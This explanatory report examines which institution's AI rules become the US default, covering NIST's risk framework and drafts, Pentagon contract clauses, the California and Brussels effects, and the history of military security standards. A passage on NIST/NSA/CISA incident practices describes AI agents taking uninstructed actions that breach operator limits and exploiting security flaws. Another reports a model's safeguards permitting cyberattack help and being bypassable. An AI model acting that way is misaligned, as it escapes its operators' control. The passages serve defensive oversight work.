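# Whose AI rules become the default in the United States when the civilian standards body stalls

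## What makes one institution's AI rules the default?

A standards body sets out common ways of making, measuring or describing things, so that buyers and sellers mean the same thing by the same words. The federal standards body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST cannot fine companies for ignoring its advice, so its influence comes from writing usable guidance that others adopt. For artificial intelligence, that guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide published in January 2023.

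The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the states and the bank regulators also write rules about AI, some with much more force than the civilian standards body's. Any of them could supply the de facto default, meaning the practices that organisations follow, and ask of their suppliers, even where no law requires it. Suppose a hospital chain in Ohio wants to buy an AI scheduling tool. It has to ask the seller about testing, and its lawyers are unlikely to invent the questions themselves. They will use a list that somebody else drew up, and the list most such lawyers use is the default.

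### Rules that bind and rules that do not

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses a definition of "standard", reproduced in EmilSpec's *NGS Environment*, that includes terminology, test methods and "related management systems practices", so a text on how a company should run its software can qualify. Under OMB's *Circular A-119* (2020), federal agencies draw on the private sector's expertise and keep government-only standards to a minimum where an existing standard would work. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 put that policy into law. It also authorised NIST to coordinate conformity assessment, which means checking products and organisations against a standard.

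Companies may follow all, part or none of a voluntary framework. A contract term binds only those who sign it, and if one party breaks it, the other can withhold payment, end the contract or sue. Supervisory guidance, a bank regulator's statement of good practice, falls between the two. It isn't legally binding, but examiners work from it, and a bank that ignores it will have to explain why. A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and the government can punish violations.

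A text with no legal force can still spread more widely than a statute, though, if thousands of contracts include it and the statute binds only a few dozen companies.

### What the AI RMF contains

Congress called for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST describes it as voluntary and suited to any sector and any use. The agency drafted it in public, issuing a formal request for information, holding three workshops and taking comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The first part explains how to think about AI risk and describes the traits of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, security and fairness. The practical guidance is in the second part, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) reproduces. It has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence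 long.

Govern covers the organisation's policies, roles and tolerance for risk; one subcategory is an inventory of its AI systems, with the resources to maintain it. Under Map, the organisation documents a system's context, including what it is for, who will use it and in what setting. Measure covers testing and tracking, including monitoring how a system behaves in production. Manage covers responding to the risks found, such as having a mechanism for switching off a system whose results stray from its intended use, with somebody responsible for using that mechanism.

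These are outcomes, and they don't specify how often to test or how many errors are too many. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and that users may select among the subcategories. The framework is therefore easy to adopt, but it is hard to check whether a company follows it, because two companies could both truthfully say they do and have few practices in common. A narrower, more exact set of rules could displace parts of the framework before NIST finishes the revision that the White House ordered in July 2025. NIST (2026) was still issuing technical drafts in November, however, including one on attacks against AI agents.

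### Four other rule-writers

The Pentagon sets rules for the companies it buys from through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), and it can withhold contracts from those that don't comply. Some DFARS clauses also bind suppliers the Pentagon doesn't pay directly, because contractors must include them in their subcontracts. Formally, these rules apply only to defence work.

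The intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, can also withhold contracts. They can deny a company's staff the clearances needed to see secret material, and deny the company permission to run a product on a classified network. Few firms need either, but those few may include frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A change in how a frontier developer works can affect all its customers. Secrecy is the obvious obstacle to these agencies' rules becoming the default, because a company cannot copy a rule it is not allowed to read.

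A state legislature can regulate companies that do business with the state's residents, wherever those companies are based. It can deny them lawful access to the state's market, and the state's attorney general can sue them. The size of that market matters a lot. California had 39 million people in 2022 (WQLN, 2022), and Californians accounted for roughly one-eighth of US consumer spending in 2020. The states' weakness is preemption, by which federal law can displace a state rule regardless of the size of the state's market.

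The main federal bank regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They influence banks and, through what banks buy, the firms that sell to banks. They can withhold a good supervisory rating or approval for a merger. They also repeatedly send examiners to look at how a bank operates. A state attorney general, by contrast, usually sees the inside of a company only after something has gone wrong.

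### From rule to practice

The most direct way for an institution to make its AI rules the default is to write them into contracts. A contract term reaches further if it includes a flow-down requirement, which obliges the contractor to impose the same term on its subcontractors. DFARS 252.204-7012, a cybersecurity clause, has such a requirement. According to *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a summary by the defence industry's information-sharing centre, ND-ISAC, the clause goes into every contract except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. The contractor must then put it into subcontracts that involve covered defence information (roughly, sensitive but unclassified military data) or operationally critical support. A commercial AI model that a vendor sells unchanged to everyone may fall within the off-the-shelf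 exception.

Textron Systems' *Prime Contract W58RGZ 21 D 0059* lists requirements for the company's suppliers, including basic safeguarding of information systems and bans on Kaspersky software and ByteDance applications. Law Insider's *Common use of DFARS Clauses Clause in Contracts* includes a sample clause on assessment against SP 800-171, a NIST security publication. NIST wrote the text and the Pentagon made it binding, so the rules that have spread could be called either institution's.

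Bank examinations do not require such a signature. An examiner asks how a bank tests a model, compares the answer with the guidance and writes up the gaps. The bank then asks its vendor for the missing test results. Guidance written for banks therefore changes the work of a software firm that has no direct contact with examiners.

A statute can require a practice directly or rely on a standard that another body wrote. A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it follows a named standard. The standard stays voluntary, but a company that ignores it loses that protection. Incorporation by reference, in which a rule-maker cites an outside document instead of writing its own requirements, is stronger because it makes a voluntary document binding on everyone the rule covers. A state that uses either method may end up spreading NIST's practices rather than its own.

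Courts can also make a framework the default, though more slowly. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and a published framework is useful evidence of what that care is. Lawyers plan for this well before a judge rules. When NIST circulated a preliminary draft on cybersecurity for AI, with comments due in January 2026, *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, raised the possibility of a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This was a guess about a draft from a firm that sells legal advice, but such a guess can come true if enough clients act on it. Following common practice does not guarantee that a company will avoid liability, however. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats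 liable for lacking working radio receivers, although most of the trade did without them.

The least formal route is the customer questionnaire, a spreadsheet of security and AI questions that a purchasing department sends before it will sign a contract. Its only force comes from the buyer's wish to avoid trouble. But a vendor that answers many of these questionnaires wants to give every customer the same answers, and the easiest way to do that is to follow one set of practices.

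### Why organisations grow alike

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) attributes this kind of convergence among organisations to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because organisations that do not know what works copy those that seem to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of this similarity.

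All three pressures can spread an AI rule. A DFARS clause is coercive. A retailer that copies a bank's list of models because none of its own staff know what good AI oversight looks like is responding to uncertainty. A risk manager who leaves that bank for an insurer and sets up the same committees there exerts normative pressure. But a company that adopts a practice mainly to look respectable has little reason to do it well, so more companies may adopt the practice than carry it out properly.

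Vogel gave markets a larger part. His "California effect", from the 1995 book *Trading Up*, starts with a big, rich market that has strict rules. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) explains that firms must meet those rules to sell there. Once they have paid to comply, they save money by making similar products for everyone, and they gain if their home government imposes the same rules on their rivals. The example in the WQLN interview was German carmakers, who asked for stricter European emission rules in the 1970s because so much of their market was in California. The opposite is the "Delaware effect", in which states relax their rules on company charters to attract the fees.

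Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make the California effect likely:

- the rule concerns the product itself rather than the way a firm makes it;
- the strict market is large relative to the lenient one;
- the change costs little relative to the value of access;
- the firm's main export market is significantly stricter than its home.

The condition about products is the hardest one for AI rules to meet. Steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so a foreign buyer has no reason to care how it was made. Much of the AI RMF similarly covers how developers work. Nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whether its maker keeps an inventory of its AI systems, so a rule requiring one will spread only if buyers demand proof.

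The evidence on the California effect is mixed, and it divides roughly between product standards and rules on how factories operate. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* supports *Trading up*, using developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards. In *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) used data on American states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. They measured the overall cost of pollution abatement, much of which concerns how factories operate, so their result limits the theory more than it refutes it.

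Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied the argument to the European Union. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) sets out five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules govern business elsewhere without a treaty, and *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) covers them more briefly.

The jurisdiction needs a large market. American carmakers, which sold virtually no cars in Europe, barely reacted to its recycling rules for vehicles, while Japanese and Korean makers adjusted. The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish violations. It must prefer strict rules, because a firm that meets the strictest rule has usually met the milder ones. It must regulate inelastic targets, meaning ones that can't move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the firm's conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that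 separate versions for separate markets are impossible or not worth the money.

Which rules become the default depends largely on non-divisibility, meaning that a company can't easily follow different rules in different markets. The barrier can be legal. The EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell after American authorities had cleared it, and a merger cannot go ahead in one place only. It can also be technical, as when Google had difficulty isolating its European data, or economic, as when Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 per cent of its production. When companies can cheaply vary what they do by market, one market's rules don't spread this way. Film distributors sold DVDs with regional codes, for example, and multinationals keep different holiday policies in different countries. Bradford also distinguishes a de facto effect, in which firms change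 what they do, from a de jure one, in which other governments later copy the rule.

None of the American rule-writers easily meets all five conditions. California's consumers are unlikely to move away because of its AI rules, but a company can avoid defence rules by declining defence work. Much software can also follow different rules for different customers by changing a setting. Making separate versions of the underlying model is harder, because training a second one may cost nearly as much as training the first.

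### One product, three customers

A hypothetical vendor sells one AI product to a defence contractor, a bank and a Californian retailer, and each customer insists on a rule that the other two do not need. For each rule, the vendor might compare the added yearly cost of extending it to the other two customers with the yearly cost of keeping separate versions. If extending the rule costs less, all three customers get the strict version.

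| Invented rule | Who insists on it | Added cost of extending it | Cost of separate versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before each release | Bank | $40,000 | $150,000 | Applies to all |
| No shoppers' records in training data without consent | Californian retailer | $60,000 | $400,000 | Applies to all |
| Dedicated servers run by vetted staff | Defence contractor | $240,000 | $90,000 | Contractor only |

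Testing spreads because one test serves every copy of the same software, and the main drawback is slower releases. The training rule spreads because the vendor would otherwise need a second model. The servers cost $120,000 for each additional customer, so the vendor uses them only for the contractor. If a cloud company offered suitable servers for less than $45,000 per customer, the vendor would apply the Pentagon's server rule to the retailer too.

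The bank now buys a product that meets California's rule as well as its own, so the product is stricter than any single customer required. Bradford notes that this can happen when several regulators are each strict about something different. The vendor may also give up defence work. Serving the contractor costs $120,000 for its servers plus $90,000 for the separate arrangement, and if the contract earns less than $210,000 before those costs, the vendor drops it and the defence rule reaches nobody through that firm.

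### How to recognise a default

Private contracts are the best place to find evidence that an institution's AI rules have become the default. Wording from a DFARS clause is good evidence when it appears in a contractor's agreement with a firm that supplies only its civilian business, because someone chose to put it there. A subcontract that repeats the clause is poor evidence, since the contractor had no choice about including it.

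Court and insurance records also provide evidence of which framework is the default. A judge who measures a company's care against a framework the company never adopted is treating that framework as the default. An insurer does the same when it asks about the framework on an application form or sets the premium by the answer. A mention in a plaintiff's complaint is weaker evidence, because lawyers cite whatever helps their case.

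The hardest test of whether an institution's rules are the default is whether firms outside its legal reach adopt them. For example, a retailer with no banking licence might have independent staff challenge its models, or a company with no Californian customers might follow California's rule. A web page that names the AI RMF proves little, because users may pick freely from the framework. An up-to-date inventory and an employee with the authority to switch a system off are stronger evidence of adoption. It can still be unclear whose rules a firm is following, since both NIST and a bank regulator may recommend an inventory. The firm's wording can help identify the source, because a company that files its work under "govern, map, measure, manage" is using NIST's terms.

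## Has the civilian standards body stalled?

NIST is producing more AI guidance than talk of a stall suggests, but nearly all of it is in draft. The AI RMF, which companies already cite, has been under revision for more than sixteen months. The government's testing of the most capable models has moved largely out of public view, and NIST has lost much of its influence over that testing.

"Stalled" could mean that NIST is writing nothing, that it is working but keeping the results secret, or that its work no longer affects what the government decides. The evidence for secrecy and lost influence is strong, but only for frontier models. The claim that NIST is writing nothing applies to little besides the AI RMF revision.

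NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads the AI RMF, while a separate centre tests advanced models. That centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Because the laboratory leads the AI RMF, the centre's troubles don't explain the framework's delay.

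### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The centre's latest name comes from *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an executive order the White House (2026) published on 29 September. President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". According to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), the order applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, and leaves existing laws unchanged. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The draft was therefore due by 28 November.

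Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but federal usage now also includes spam filters. A president can decide what agencies call a technology, but only Congress can change a statute's wording, so the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act keeps its name and definitions. Contracts and state laws that cite the AI RMF still refer to the same document.

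NIST had given its 2017 topic page the new title *Super intelligence* by the afternoon after the order, but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. NIST's drafts belonged to series such as AI 800 until August, but new ones have appeared as SP 2400 since the order. A purchasing department that searches for NIST's "AI" guidance may now miss the newest drafts.

### Many drafts, few finished texts

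In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Sixteen months later, the framework's online edition and its main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, both list a revision as in progress, and the main page gives no completion date. That isn't unusually long for NIST, which took about two years to produce the first version after Congress called for it, but making deletions ought to take less time than writing a new framework.

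How much NIST has to revise depends on what it counts as a reference. Cutting a mention of climate would change little. But fairness is one of the framework's seven traits of a trustworthy system, and the opening summary discusses how AI can worsen or reduce inequitable outcomes. If NIST decides that the instruction covers those passages, it will have to rewrite one of the seven traits and any practical guidance that depends on it. A company that adopts version 1.0 today has little reason to worry about changes to the parts on inventories or monitoring, but more reason to worry about the parts on bias.

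Several other projects are still plans:

- **Control overlays for securing AI systems.** NIST proposed these in a concept paper in August 2025. An overlay is a selection from the agency's large catalogue of security controls, adjusted to one kind of system, so that a security team need not work out for itself which controls suit an AI agent.
- **The agent standards initiative.** This is a programme of work, which NIST announced early in 2026 with the aim that AI agents should act securely for their users and work with one another.
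- **The critical infrastructure profile.** A concept note of 7 April 2026 describes a guide that would point the operators of such infrastructure to specific AI RMF practices.

The cybersecurity profile for AI is further along. KPMG describes it as an initial preliminary draft, the stage before NIST's formal public draft. The profile would extend NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and NIST expects companies to use it alongside that framework and the AI RMF.

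NIST has also issued several drafts on how to test AI. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers how to make test results valid and reproducible, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) followed in August. It concerns evaluation across many kinds of application, and its comment period closed on 6 October. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift means the extra ability that a person gains from using a model, and evaluators worry most about uplift in dangerous work such as making weapons. NIST intends the terms in its November draft, a taxonomy of attacks, to feed into later standards and practice guides.

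The evaluation platform is a service rather than a text. Kelley (2026) reported on 27 July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that the platform would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive data helps because developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen.

The best evidence against a general stall is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a finished document that NIST's testing centre wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Version 1.0 lists ten voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits. The three agencies do not treat an attacker's planted instruction as the primary cause of a control incident, because somebody did instruct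 the agent. They also define a near-miss as a breach that was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

The ten practices run from preparation to reporting, and they are far more concrete than the AI RMF. Where the framework asks for some mechanism to switch a system off, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to:

- give an agent only the access that its task requires;
- restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route them through a monitored gateway;
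- run it on infrastructure that they use once and discard;
- assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws.

Developers should also rehearse their response to incidents and work with independent outside auditors. The practices are intended for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The agencies left a common scale for incident severity to future work.

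NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May, with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the published findings on 2 November. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Five months is quick for any standards body to turn a workshop into a usable set of practices, which suggests that NIST can still finish a text when other agencies want it.

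| Work | Promised or begun | Delivered | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF revision | Ordered 23 July 2025 | No new version; 1.0 still in use | Revision under way |
| Control overlays | August 2025 | Concept paper | Plan |
| Cybersecurity profile for AI | Comments due January 2026 | Preliminary draft | Draft |
| Benchmark testing practices | Comments due 31 March 2026 | Initial public draft | Draft |
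| Agent standards initiative | Early 2026 | Programme announced | Plan |
| Critical infrastructure profile | 7 April 2026 | Concept note | Plan |
| White House testing framework | Ordered 2 June 2026, due in 60 days | Complete by the deadline, unpublished | Final but secret |
| Evaluation platform | 27 July 2026 | Platform unveiled | Service |
| TEVV-Athlon framework | 7 August 2026 | Initial public draft | Draft |
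| Incident practices | October 2026 | Version 1.0 | Final |
| Taxonomy of attacks | 9 November 2026 | Initial public draft | Draft |
| Uplift testing practices | 24 November 2026 | Initial public draft | Draft |

Some of the centre's drafts have remained drafts for a long time. Under its original name, it released a second public draft of guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models in January 2025, and NIST's list of later updates doesn't include a final version. The benchmark draft has been pending since March. A draft can still influence companies, and KPMG, like Crowell & Moring, thought that regulators might use the cybersecurity profile as a benchmark. But a lawyer writing a five-year supply contract will hesitate to cite a text that could change next spring, which gives another institution's final rule an advantage even if the NIST draft is better.

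### What the testing centre stopped publishing

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. One director took the job in April 2026 and lost it within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director.

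The same report's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad. On 26 June Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let it continue its work and, as far as possible, to publish. One of the two, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who had given the order, according to Gizmodo's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* account. The centre was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

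The administration does not appear to have explained the order in public, and the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The *Journal*'s headline connected the order with growing national-security concerns. That motive is plausible, because a detailed account of how well a model attacks computer networks could help an attacker.

CAISI has published some findings since the *Journal*'s story. It assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the story. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The model seemed to resist hijacking and attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that people who run such a model on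 their own machines can still circumvent its safeguards. NIST's list of updates also includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model from August, and joint work with the British institute.

The centre has therefore kept publishing guidance and findings about Chinese models. The public has lost findings about American models, but most of those results were probably never public anyway. While Chris Fall was the centre's director, NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations under agreements with frontier developers, some of unreleased models, and the updates name only a handful. Outsiders can still learn something about the centre's methods from its Chinese assessments and its drafts, but a buyer cannot get a government test result for the American model it is about to purchase.

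### The unpublished testing framework

The White House finished its own framework for testing frontier models in August, but most companies have never seen it. The framework stems from an executive order dated 2 June. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could find out whether the government would treat a model as a "covered frontier model".

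A White House official told reporters that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish it, and CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents.

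Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people briefed at White House meetings, whose account is reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They say it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release, during which the developer limits its own employees' access, stores the model in a high-security environment and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form rather than early versions.

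Access logs and secure storage are ordinary practices that many firms could copy. The three laboratories that saw a draft can build them into their routines and perhaps ask the same of their suppliers. Smaller developers know the framework only from news reports, so it may become common practice among a few frontier developers without becoming a default in the wider market. The same White House asked AI companies in September to police themselves under a voluntary pact, but has not said how it will monitor them.

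### Who decides, and who reports to whom

NIST has also lost influence over the government's own decisions. Under Fall, NIST described the centre as industry's primary contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. The June order gave the classified tests to other agencies and, as Budd noted, let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work the centre was already doing, according to *Journal* reporting cited by Gizmodo.

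Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the clearest example. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, formally decided to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, with export controls. The centre seems to have run tests days before Anthropic's model went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the centre played only a peripheral part. It also had little role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The article argues for a stronger centre and so may overstate its current weakness, but the division of tasks in the June order supports its account.

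Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people see this as an opportunity because they think a centre closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. They also think its experts were plainly too far from the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

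Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in this area. The risk of interference is greater for test results than for guidance. A security engineer can judge advice to restrict an agent's network connections on its merits, whoever gives it, but cannot repeat a classified test of an unreleased model and so has to trust the people who ran it.

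The evidence so far supports the critics, because a White House official reportedly helped to stop the centre's publications before the new reporting arrangement began. As of early November, the centre still had no permanent director and a budget of no more than $10 million, despite its proximity to the president.

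## How did military cybersecurity rules reach private contractors?

Military cybersecurity rules reached private companies mainly through purchasing. In the 1980s the Pentagon wrote a security standard for computers, and federal buyers began asking for products that met it. Since 2013 the Pentagon has put security terms into its contracts and made contractors pass them on to their suppliers. The contract terms have reached far more firms than the product standard did. But the Pentagon has never checked most of those firms, and in July 2026 it suspended a plan to have outside assessors check them.

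### The Orange Book

The Pentagon published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover, in 1983 and reissued it as a department standard in 1985. People with different clearances were sharing the same military computers, and purchasing officers could not reliably tell whether a machine would keep a secret file from a user without the right clearance. A centre at the NSA therefore examined commercial products and gave each one a class, from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). Each class from C2 upwards kept the requirements of the class below and added more.

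| Class | Name | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing; for products that failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary protection | Users log in and decide who else may use their files |
| C2 | Controlled access | A log of each individual's security-related actions; no leftover data in memory or disk space that passes to another user |
| B1 | Labelled security | Labels such as "secret" on data, and access rules that users cannot override |
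| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the security policy, and a search for hidden channels through which data could leak |
| B3 | Security domains | A security core that checks every access and is small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | Verified design | The same functions as B3, with a formal specification of the design and proof that it fits the policy model |

On a C2 system, the owner of a secret file can give anyone permission to read it. A B1 system compares the file's label with the reader's clearance and refuses access if the clearance is too low, even if the owner has given permission.

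Most vendors that sought a rating aimed for C2 or B1. A 1987 national policy gave federal agencies five years to bring shared systems with sensitive data up to C2, which created a large and predictable market. Vendors could usually reach C2 by adding features to an existing operating system. Their commercial customers wanted individual accounts and audit logs anyway, so a second version wasn't worth the money. Few customers outside government wanted B1's labels, so several Unix vendors sold B1 as a separate edition. In the terms Bradford later used, C2 was non-divisible and B1 was divisible.

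Vendors usually had to redesign the core of their systems to reach B2 or higher, and for A1 they also had to verify the design mathematically. Honeywell's SCOMP became the first A1 system in the mid-1980s, and very few others followed. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years developing an A1 system for its VAX computers, then cancelled it in 1990 before putting it on general sale, partly because it expected too few buyers.

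The evaluations were also slow, and a rating covered only one version in one configuration. Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in July 1995, when its successor was already on sale, and the rating applied only to a machine with no network connection. An office that ran the newer version on a network was therefore using a product the NSA had not rated.

### The Common Criteria

By the early 1990s, European governments and Canada had written their own criteria, so a vendor selling in several countries could face several evaluations of the same product. The United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, which first appeared in 1996 and became an international standard in 1999. The Pentagon dropped the Orange Book in 2002.

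Each Orange Book class combined required security features with a level of scrutiny, and the Common Criteria separated the two. Buyers can write a protection profile, which describes what a type of product, such as a firewall, should do. The vendor writes a security target, which lists what its own product does. An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, describes how thoroughly the evaluators checked those claims. A product can therefore earn a high level for a few modest claims, so a buyer has to read the security target as well as the assurance level.

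Commercial laboratories now did the testing under government supervision, and vendors paid them. Under an arrangement made in 2000, member countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. Most vendors again sought mid-level certificates, because EAL4 was about as far as they could take an existing product without rebuilding it, and a higher certificate brought no extra recognition abroad. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002.

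Both schemes assessed products, so they could not show whether a contractor installed a product properly, removed former employees' accounts or noticed an intruder. To control those things, the Pentagon had to regulate the contractor's conduct.

### From NIST's catalogue to a contract clause

The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the civilian standards body, now called NIST, responsible for security standards on most unclassified federal systems and left classified ones to the military. When the Pentagon later worried about unclassified data on contractors' computers, NIST had already written most of the standards it needed.

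NIST's main catalogue of security controls is SP 800-53, which dates from 2005. Its current edition has more than a thousand controls and refinements, on subjects from passwords to fire protection. Federal agencies must choose from it according to how much harm a failure would cause. The catalogue was too large for most contractors, so in 2015 NIST published a shorter set for them, SP 800-171. NIST took the controls for moderate-risk federal systems and removed those that only a government agency could carry out, those that did little for confidentiality, and those it expected companies to have in place already. Revision 2 of SP 800-171 has 110 requirements.

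SP 800-171 is about confidentiality, so a factory can meet all 110 requirements and still have no good plan for keeping its production line running during an attack. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's certification scheme.

A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to follow SP 800-171. The Pentagon introduced the clause in 2013 with selected controls from SP 800-53, switched it to SP 800-171 in 2015 and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. The clause also requires them to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so investigators can examine them.

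For several years, a contractor's promise to comply was enough. Since November 2020, the Pentagon has also required most contractors under the clause to score themselves. A firm starts at 110 and subtracts five, three or one for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much the gap matters, so the score can fall as low as −203. The firm enters the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, and usually nobody checks the score.

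### How a login rule reaches a machine shop

Multifactor login means proving who you are in two different ways, such as with a password and a code from a phone. Control IA-2 in SP 800-53 covers it, with separate rules for administrators' accounts and ordinary accounts. For contractors, NIST combined those rules in requirement 3.5.3 of SP 800-171, which requires multifactor login for administrators whenever they sign in and for everyone else when they sign in over a network.

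Suppose an aircraft maker with a Pentagon contract hires a twelve-person machine shop to make a bracket and sends it a controlled drawing. The DFARS clause requires the aircraft maker to include the same clause in the shop's order. Although the shop has never dealt with the Pentagon, under that order it must meet 110 security requirements, including multifactor login. The shop loses five points from its assessment score if it has no multifactor login, or three if only its administrators and remote users have it.

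The Pentagon later added a certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it also plans to extend to AI. Under CMMC, a firm that scores at least 88 can win work but must fix the remaining gaps within 180 days. With one exception for encryption, the firm may postpone only requirements worth one point. Multifactor login is worth more, so the shop needs it before it gets the order. Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2025), subcontractors must also file their own self-assessment results and statements of continuing compliance. The aircraft maker cannot look up the shop's score in the government database, so it has to ask the shop for it.

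Some large contractors go further than the rules require. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they increasingly ask small suppliers to meet the 110 requirements even when the work involves no controlled data, in case the contractors need to share some later. This practice is better evidence of a de facto default than an ordinary flow-down is, although the suppliers are still doing defence work.

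The shop can limit the rules' reach, however, by keeping controlled drawings on two separate computers with their own accounts and applying the 110 requirements only there. CSIS lists a separate environment like this among the things a contractor may have to buy. SP 800-171 applies to the systems that handle the controlled data, so isolating that data keeps most of the rules from applying to the rest of the business.

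### What audits and lawsuits found

Many firms that accepted the clause did not follow it. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply required controls such as multifactor login. That finding led to CMMC, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. When the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were in violation, as CSIS notes. Ten firms are too few to give a reliable rate for an industry of about 200,000, and missing one requirement is enough for a violation. Still, if half of all contractors complied fully, ten firms picked at random would all fail only about one time in a thousand.

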